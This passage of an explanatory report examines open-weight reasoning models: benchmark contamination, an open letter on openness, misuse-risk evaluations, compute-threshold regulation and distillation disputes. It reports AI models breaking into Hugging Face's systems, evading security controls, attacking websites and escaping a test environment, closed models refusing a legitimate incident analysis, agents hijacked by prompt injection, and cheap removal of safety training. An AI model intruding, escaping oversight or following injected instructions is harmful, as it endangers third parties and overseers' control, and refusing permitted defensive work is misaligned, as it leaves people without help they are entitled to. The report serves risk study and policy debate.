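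Both studies had Qwen's weights, but neither could search the text Alibaba had trained it on. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* had to argue indirectly too. It found that the newer Qwen3-8B also improved with incorrect rewards, and took this as "prima facie" evidence of contamination. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, concludes that nobody can prove exactly why these Qwen models behave as they do, and that this has confounded many early studies.

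Because Olmo 3 is fully open, outsiders could confirm that its training data contained test questions, which they could only have suspected from the weights alone. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo's non-reasoning model. The team had tried to remove such overlaps with a filter that discarded training examples containing at least half of a test question's eight-word sequences, but the copies remained. The team corrected the data after the discovery.

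The search also found reworded versions of test problems. For example, one problem in a programming test is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program for the same task. Every problem in that test had at least one such equivalent, as did 76% of problems in a harder programming set. Ordinary filters rarely catch these equivalents, and the best single filter removed only 6.5% of the matches.

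To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, including the one left out of training. When the researchers mixed in reworded problems at the rate they had estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000, scores on the left-out half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related test did not improve, although Olmo scored close to chance on that test. The study also counts as equivalent some more general tasks that a programmer would normally learn from, so not every match is a flaw in the test.

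Open data also make cleaner experiments possible. The *Olmo 3* team trained its base model with random rewards on reinforcement learning problems that did not overlap with its tests. A jump in test scores would have suggested memorised answers. The team reports that this control confirmed its tests were uncontaminated. With correct rewards, the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose. This is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, though in Yue and colleagues' experiments the base model sometimes caught up only after more than 32 attempts.

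### The open letter of July 2026

In the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), published on 24 July 2026, technology companies made a broader case for openness and urged American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft led the effort, and 235 organisations had signed by 2 August. About 270 have now signed.

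The letter admits that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It makes four claims about safety and security in reply:

- Closed models are not safe just because they are closed. Attackers can break into them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.
- If everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.
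- A large community can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards.
- Defenders need models with capabilities comparable to those of attackers.

The withdrawal of Fable supports the claim about single points of failure, since one order left every customer without the model. The studies of R1 and gpt-oss only partly support the claim about outside examination. The letter compares open weights to open-source software, in which a programmer can read the faulty line, fix it and publish the fix. Nobody can yet read a model's weights that way, and the ZebraLogic copies were found through the training data. The letter calls for public investment in shared datasets but doesn't commit its signatories to publishing their own.

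Most signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips that run the models, while Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out such chips. Hugging Face distributes open models and, as The Stack reports, has reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Uber and Spotify would benefit from cheaper AI, and CrowdStrike sells security services. Goodfire, which employs all but one of the researchers behind *Reasoning Theater*, also signed, as did Mozilla and Interconnects.

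OpenAI signed the letter later than most, although it earns its money mainly from closed models. Signing did not oblige it to release anything. Amazon and Google signed while holding large stakes in Anthropic, which did not sign and published its own position three days later. The Allen Institute for AI, whose Olmo models are much more transparent than the letter asks for, is not among the signatories.

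### Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model

Eight days before the letter, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading models from commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours, whereas the team says it would usually take days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left the company's systems.

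Hugging Face did not name the closed models in its first account. Fortune (2026) reports that a later, more technical account identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

Hugging Face says an existing monitoring system, which uses language models it doesn't name, detected the attack. Its account mentions GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, only for the later analysis. The popular version of the story slightly overstates the model's role. Fortune's first article, for example, says Hugging Face used it both to detect the attack and to understand its scope.

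On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open model had helped an American company respond to American models that had gone out of control. The episode strongly supports the letter's claim that closed models can fail dangerously.

Hugging Face's experience is weaker support for the claim that defenders need capabilities comparable to attackers'. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the log, even though it was months behind the best closed models at hacking and the attackers included an OpenAI model more capable than any on sale. Hugging Face mainly needed a model that would accept the material and that it could run privately. The company advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident, but adds that its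 experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Trusted access, weaker models and attackers

Closed laboratories can reply that trusted access is the better remedy. Under this arrangement, a developer checks who its customers are and relaxes the safeguards for those with a legitimate need, as Anthropic already does with Mythos. With access to Mythos, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2. But an organisation has to obtain access before an emergency, and a government can cut it off, as the June order showed. Hugging Face would also have had to send the stolen credentials in its log to another company.

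Developers can also invite outside researchers to study their models. OpenAI (2026) is working with METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from advanced AI, on an independent assessment of how its models behaved during the intrusion. No study of an open model could have shown this. However, OpenAI chooses whom to invite, while anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiments on R1 and publish an unwelcome result.

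A more serious objection is that findings from weaker models may not apply to the frontier. In *Reasoning Theater*, the probe could predict the full R1's answer much earlier than the answers of its smaller distilled versions on the same easy questions, so traces may become less informative as models improve. In R1, on the easier questions, written doubts also tended to follow changes in the activations, while in gpt-oss they tended to come first. A result from one open model therefore can't be assumed to hold for Claude or GPT. The methods carry over more easily, because a closed laboratory can train the same kind of probe on its own model. Outsiders can also now test these methods much closer to the frontier, using open models as strong as Kimi K3.

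Attackers may also gain as much from open weights as defenders do. An attacker who runs GLM-5.2 privately has the same advantages as Hugging Face. Defenders can apply for trusted access to closed models, whereas a criminal would have to deceive the provider. If trusted-access programmes became quick and reliable enough to cover small companies and foreign hospitals, defenders would need open weights less, and attackers would get a larger share of their benefit. But at the time of the breach, only a limited group of organisations could use Mythos, and Hugging Face had to find another model during an emergency.

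## What are the risks of releasing reasoning models openly?

The main danger is that somebody uses a published model to attack computer systems or make a biological weapon, and the model's developer can do nothing to stop them. The size of this risk depends on what the model can do and what people can already get elsewhere. In 2025, the best tests suggested that new open-weight models added little to either threat. By the second half of 2026, the evidence on hacking looked more worrying, while the best evidence on biology still came from tests of year-old models.

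### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. In March 2023 Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved users, but people shared the weights anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites this release as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce.

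A developer may still learn something about how people use its model, depending on where they run it. A company that specialises in hosting models knows which model it is running and could help look for misuse, but someone with bad intentions would avoid such a company. The size of the largest models is only a weak barrier to running them on rented chips instead. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 16 chips that Kimi K3 needs would cost $32 an hour.

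Developers train reasoning models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. Most users would not have to do this themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face offers thousands of versions of advanced open models with the safeguards deliberately removed.

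This limits what safety tests can establish. A developer tests one set of weights, but people may use any of the modified versions that follow, and Toh and Jain argue that a good result for the original is poor evidence about those versions. Some providers of closed models also let customers train a model further, and researchers have removed safeguards that way, but the provider can notice and stop it.

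### What does a release add?

Kapoor and colleagues, who include staff of Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla, propose a test of a release's marginal risk with six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how serious the threat is without open models.
3. Establish how well society already defends against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse than existing tools or closed models do.
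5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found only one that covered every step. They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people considerable, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce and had already led to harm. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws low, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and no evidence had emerged that criminals were using open models for this purpose.

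The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. It remains unclear how much the model added to what the hackers could have done with other tools.

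The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 gave attackers something new, but only a moderate improvement on what they could already download. An attacker of modest skill who had broken into a small company's network could already use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to try to take it over. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average in a 32-step simulated attack, and K3 reached step 17. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which the agencies had previously seen four closed models do. On ExploitBench, which tests browser attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (CAISI had earlier measured 21%). K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks.

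Releasing a model as good as the strongest American ones, when no similar open model existed, would add far more risk than K3 did. Those models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. They gained full control in about 20 of the 41 browser tasks. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs 22 attempts with a model that succeeds 10% of the time, but only three with one that succeeds 65% of the time.

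Comparable closed models were already on sale, but the agencies had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove. The risk added by the hypothetical release therefore depends partly on how well those safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a route deliberately built in for the attacker, so a real company would usually be harder to break into. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also notes that defenders get some time to prepare while only closed models have a given ability.

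Small additions could also accumulate quickly. Six more gains like K3's eight points on ExploitBench would take open models past the leading American models' average of 76%. The test also provides no way to weigh harms against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing dangerous requests brought refusals close to zero and left its other abilities intact. The researchers then trained one version further on biology tasks with web search, and another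 on 264 hacking challenges.

They compared these altered versions of gpt-oss with three open models (R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal biology test and did worse on the other three, but it was generally the best of the open models. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with web search. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

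Training for hacking achieved little. The altered model scored below o3, and none of the models completed any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention. In biology, taking the most common of many answers did not raise the score. Extra inference compute therefore did not make this model dangerous, though it may do more for a stronger one.

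OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. Its comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give those models the same hostile training. But the researchers used small training sets and simple software tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI made the decision under its own rules, without outside oversight, though it did at least publish its evidence. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

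Because small additions can accumulate, Wallace and colleagues recommend also judging each model by its absolute level of danger.

### Safeguards in Chinese open models

American government testers have repeatedly found weak safeguards in Chinese open models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The American models included gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, so the difference probably comes more from safety training than from openness.

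R1-0528 also put its users at risk. A model that works as an agent reads emails, documents and web pages, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. But when the requests weren't openly malicious, it never refused any of ten tasks that required developing a working exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

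GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Frequent refusals also cause problems, as Hugging Face found after its break-in.

CAISI calls its results a lower bound because it tested GLM-5.2 only by prompting, with the model's refusals still in place. Refusals in an open model therefore protect mainly against casual misuse and misuse through hosted services. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raises a different concern, that Chinese models may behave in ways ordinary evaluations do not detect. Researchers with the weights can look for such behaviour but may not find it.

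### Can a model help a novice in the laboratory?

Good answers to biology questions are only indirect evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with practical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The people judging the results did not know who had used a model.

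Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with models had a higher success rate at growing cells, 69% against 55%, but that difference could be due to chance. They also tended to get further in tasks they did not finish. Combining the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiply a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the chance with the internet alone is 20%, models would raise it to about 28%, but the true figure could be from 15% to 52%.

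The models were least useful when a task required exact details. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners could not easily spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from video than from text.

The trial does not rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants had just four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, since the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one complete project.

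The trial's greatest limitation is now the age of the models it used. GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended, and most of the work relied on earlier models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. All of these models were closed, but open models have since overtaken them. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the open models of late 2026, though it is fairly reassuring about those of 2025.

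### Safeguards built into the weights

Because refusals are so easy to remove, some developers try to keep dangerous abilities out of the model in the first place, for example by filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that this gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. Training a model to stop refusing doesn't teach it the missing material, so an attacker would first have to supply it.

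OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the cut's effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, the two did about equally well on biology. More thorough filtering could still help, since halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing all the dangerous material. But most of the altered gpt-oss's gains in biology came from ending its refusals and giving it a web browser, so a model with gaps in its knowledge may be able to look up what it lacks.

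Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. A model can write good software without knowing how to grow a virus, but finding a security flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix. Chinese developers have nevertheless started to reduce their models' hacking ability. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent did so with Hy4 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen flagship. It is not yet clear whether further training could restore this ability in the Tencent and Moonshot models. Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3.

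Researchers are also working on ways to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, and on designs that resist later changes. Critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against attackers who try to get around them, but Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss them. With the company AE Studio, Anthropic has studied "modular training strategies", which presumably aim to confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that a developer can leave out of the published version. Any such safeguard would have to withstand an attacker like the one OpenAI imagined, with expert staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

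### Anthropic's position in July 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the open letter three days after its publication. Reports had suggested that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said he agreed with much of the letter.

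He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such models are open. The most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services.

His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, whatever country they come from. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

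He proposes three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling. Amodei argues that China cannot overtake American models without American chips.
- Governments should deter distillation on an industrial scale. In his view, it lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips than they would otherwise need, though it cannot bring them level or ahead.
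- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. To be effective this would have to be global, and he thinks China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too.

Amodei disagrees with the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He wants tests to settle such questions before a model is released.

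The statement is less clear about what should happen when an open-weight model fails mandatory testing. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards and apply again, but anyone could remove those safeguards from published weights. Testing could therefore amount to a case-by-case ban on publishing sufficiently dangerous models. This would be much narrower than a general ban on open weights, but developers of open models have reason to ask who would set the threshold.

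### Replies to the case against open weights

Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a laboratory's power to revoke access is weaker than it sounds. That power comes from a contract, so it applies only to the laboratory's customers, and Krikorian thinks the people Amodei fears were never customers. Most publishers of the strongest open models are also outside the US government's reach.

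Krikorian is right that no American company can switch off DeepSeek's published models. But some attackers use closed services, and a provider that discovers them can cut them off. OpenAI has reported that hostile groups used its models. Krikorian's argument also doesn't justify publishing a model more dangerous than any already available.

Others point out that closed models do harm too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the idea that open models are inherently dangerous. It wrongly blames Claude for the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out, but its general point is still right. Ding and Anderson note that Anthropic and OpenAI reported incidents that summer in which their models evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. Kimi K3 also broke out of a British government test environment, though it did not try to breach other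 companies' sites. Open and closed models can therefore both escape human control, but only a closed model's developer can then correct it for every user.

A third reply, made in Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, is that Amodei's three measures favour whoever already owns the compute. This is most convincing for chip controls and distillation. Anthropic can keep buying and renting chips that its Chinese competitors cannot get, and a crackdown on distillation would close off the cheapest way to catch up with it. Mandatory testing need not burden small developers as much, because Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely. Measures that benefit Anthropic could still reduce a real danger.

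### Publishing methods

The danger of misuse comes mostly from published weights. A hacker cannot do much with a paper on reinforcement learning, because turning it into a capable model takes a strong base model, many chips and experienced staff. But other laboratories have all three, so published methods may speed up the competition between them.

DeepSeek's account of R1 meant that competitors didn't have to find a working method themselves. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Chinese laboratories now publish capable models every few months, and each generation builds on what developers learned, borrowed or invented for the last. If competitors match each new model sooner, the leading developers earn less from it and may cut short their safety tests to release the next one.

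Faster followers would also make a coordinated slowdown harder. If each frontier developer independently had a 90% chance of keeping an agreement to pause, the chance that all of them kept it would be 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. In addition, if the leaders paused for six months while followers four months behind continued at their old pace, the followers would end up two months ahead. A leader who expected this might refuse to pause.

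This calculation assumes that followers can advance without the leaders. Those that rely on distillation need a stronger model to learn from, so a pause at the frontier would slow them too. Reinforcement learning does not require a stronger model, so published advances in that method are a greater obstacle to a pause than published reasoning traces.

Keeping methods secret may not slow the AI race much. OpenAI kept o1's method to itself, but about four months later DeepSeek published one that worked. Researchers also change employers and take what they know with them. The argument that open methods speed up the race is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning than on measurements. Publication may only bring forward discoveries that competitors would soon have made themselves.

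A laboratory can also publish selectively. Wallace and colleagues described their hostile training of gpt-oss only in outline and kept the altered weights private, because the details might have helped attackers. Developers could likewise share training methods that mainly improve safety and withhold those that mainly improve capability, though the two are often hard to separate. DeepSeek's paper, for example, helped competitors build stronger models and also gave safety researchers a detailed account of how a reasoning model learns to reason.

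## Which rules does cheap reproduction weaken?

A team that has someone else's weights and reasoning traces can train a capable reasoning model for a few dollars. This undermines rules based on the assumption that capable models require a lot of compute, or that developers can control who learns from their models. Laws that regulate models according to their training compute are weakened most, because a copy needs so little of it. Contracts against copying are hard to enforce abroad. Export controls on AI chips probably remain more effective, since a developer that copies a model still needs chips to build the next one and serve its users.

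### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) is among the most advanced and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

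The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two reasons for using a compute threshold. Compute reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data in a single number. Developers also reserve their chips in advance, so they can tell before training whether they will exceed the threshold. The guidelines acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy for ability.

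One of the Commission's formulas for training compute is

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed and *U* the share of that speed it actually reaches. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned s1 on 16 H100s for 26 minutes, or about 7 GPU-hours. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even at full speed the total is

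16 × 1,560 × 10¹⁵ = 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is 1/400,000 of the EU's threshold. Running at half their peak speed, the same 16 chips would need about 40 years to reach it.

The line is also high compared with some much larger projects. In the table below, the figure for DeepSeek-V3 is based on six operations per active parameter per training token, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The last three figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for GPT-5 is speculative.

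| Training | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ | Compared with California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1's fine-tuning | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ at most | 1/400,000 | 1/4,000,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 | 0.66 |

DeepSeek built R1, which performed nearly as well as o1, on a base model trained with a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. V4 Pro is too near that threshold to tell whether it crosses it, because the Commission allows a 30% margin of error in compute estimates and also counts some computing outside the main training run.

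### Modified models and synthetic data

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a published model normally becomes responsible for the result, as its provider, only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If they can't know or estimate the original compute, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. The s1 run used 1,300 times less compute than the lower threshold. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its base model's pretraining. Another company could have downloaded that base model, done the same training and produced a rival to o1 without becoming the new model's provider under this rule.

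The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as support for innovation, since it spares the vast majority of developers who fine-tune models. The guidelines add that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change a model's systemic risk. But small modifications can also change the risk greatly. The original developer can easily foresee that others may cheaply remove a model's safety training, so it can test for this, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It is harder to anticipate a dangerous skill that the model learns from someone else's training examples.

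Synthetic data causes another difficulty. The Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including compute used on examples it discards. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. The compute used to train a teacher model does not count either.

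Two developers can therefore train identical models and report different totals. Suppose a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token writes 10 trillion tokens of training text, roughly the amount that the K2-Horizon team generated. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which gives

2 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or a fifth of the EU threshold. The developer has to count all of it while the text is private. A follower that trains on the same text after publication counts none of it.

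Leaving the teacher's training compute out of the student's total makes sense when the student is small. Otherwise the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which did poorly at science, would have a higher total than R1. But when the student is large and capable, the same rule omits much of the training that made it capable.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The law is meant to prevent catastrophes, including the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or $1 billion in damage (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). Lawmakers knew that the threshold might miss some dangerous models, and noted in the law's text that models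 from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing, as well as copies made by distilling those models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed both the distillation clause and the cost test, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that distilled models now fall outside the definition. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

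The lost clause would probably have covered few cheap copies anyway. The original law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A small team with a distilled model would have spent far less than either amount.

New York, like California, now defines large developers by revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year including affiliates. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of that, so it would have been exempt from the duties that apply only to large developers.

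### What thresholds can still do

Supporters of thresholds can reply that a regulator needs to find the sources of new abilities. A fine-tuned model depends on its base model and a distilled model on its teacher, so a regulator that examines the base model or teacher has seen most of what the copy can do. Test results so far mostly support this, since s1 and similar distilled models scored below their teachers.

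The base model may itself fall below a training-compute threshold, as DeepSeek-V3 did, or come from a developer outside the regulator's reach. Such a threshold also doesn't count what a model such as o1 gains from extra compute at inference. A copy can acquire its teacher model's abilities without the teacher's safeguards.

Thresholds also become too broad as computing gets cheaper, because more ordinary models cross them. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. The Commission had at least listed a review among its priorities for 2026, but it postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*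 (2026). A higher threshold would exempt ordinary models, but also more cheap and capable ones.

An alternative is to test what models can do. The AI Act already allows this to some extent. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a panel of scientists alerts it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to prove that the model is not among the most advanced. However, the Commission may designate an open-weight model only after thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

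Regulators can't test every modified version of every open model, so someone has to decide which models to test first. Compute is still useful for that, and benchmark scores could help too, though developers can tune models to do well on public benchmarks.

Another alternative is to regulate large developers as companies, regardless of what each model cost to train. California and New York do this only in part, because their revenue test applies only to developers that have already trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A revenue test can reach firms that sell no AI. New York's law covers models developed or operated in the state, so it would apparently apply to Jane Street, which is headquartered there, if the firm trained such a model for its own trading. The EU's rules depend on a developer placing a model on the market. Internal use counts only if it is essential to a product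 or service for others, or affects people's rights, so a firm that trades only its own money could probably keep a model outside the EU's rules.

Compute thresholds remain a reasonable way to identify the few developers that can advance the frontier, but they are a poor way to find every model that could do harm. Much lower thresholds would not solve this, because a threshold low enough to cover s1 would also cover anyone who ran one H100 at full speed for seven hours.

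### Who copied whom?

Closed developers try to prevent copying through their terms of service. The most detailed public account of a breach is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with the model:

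| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted | How Anthropic says it identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, programming, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
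| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use of software tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product plans |

According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which is not distillation in the strict sense but would let Claude's grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

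This account is specific, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same activity on their services. But Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, and its post includes neither the account records nor any measure of how much the answers improved their models. The quantities are large enough to matter. If Moonshot's exchanges were as long as the average example in DeepSeek's distillation set, they would contain about 18 billion tokens, four times as many as in the examples DeepSeek used to train R1. DeepSeek's share is much smaller, about 1% of the total, though s1 showed that even a thousand examples can make a large difference.

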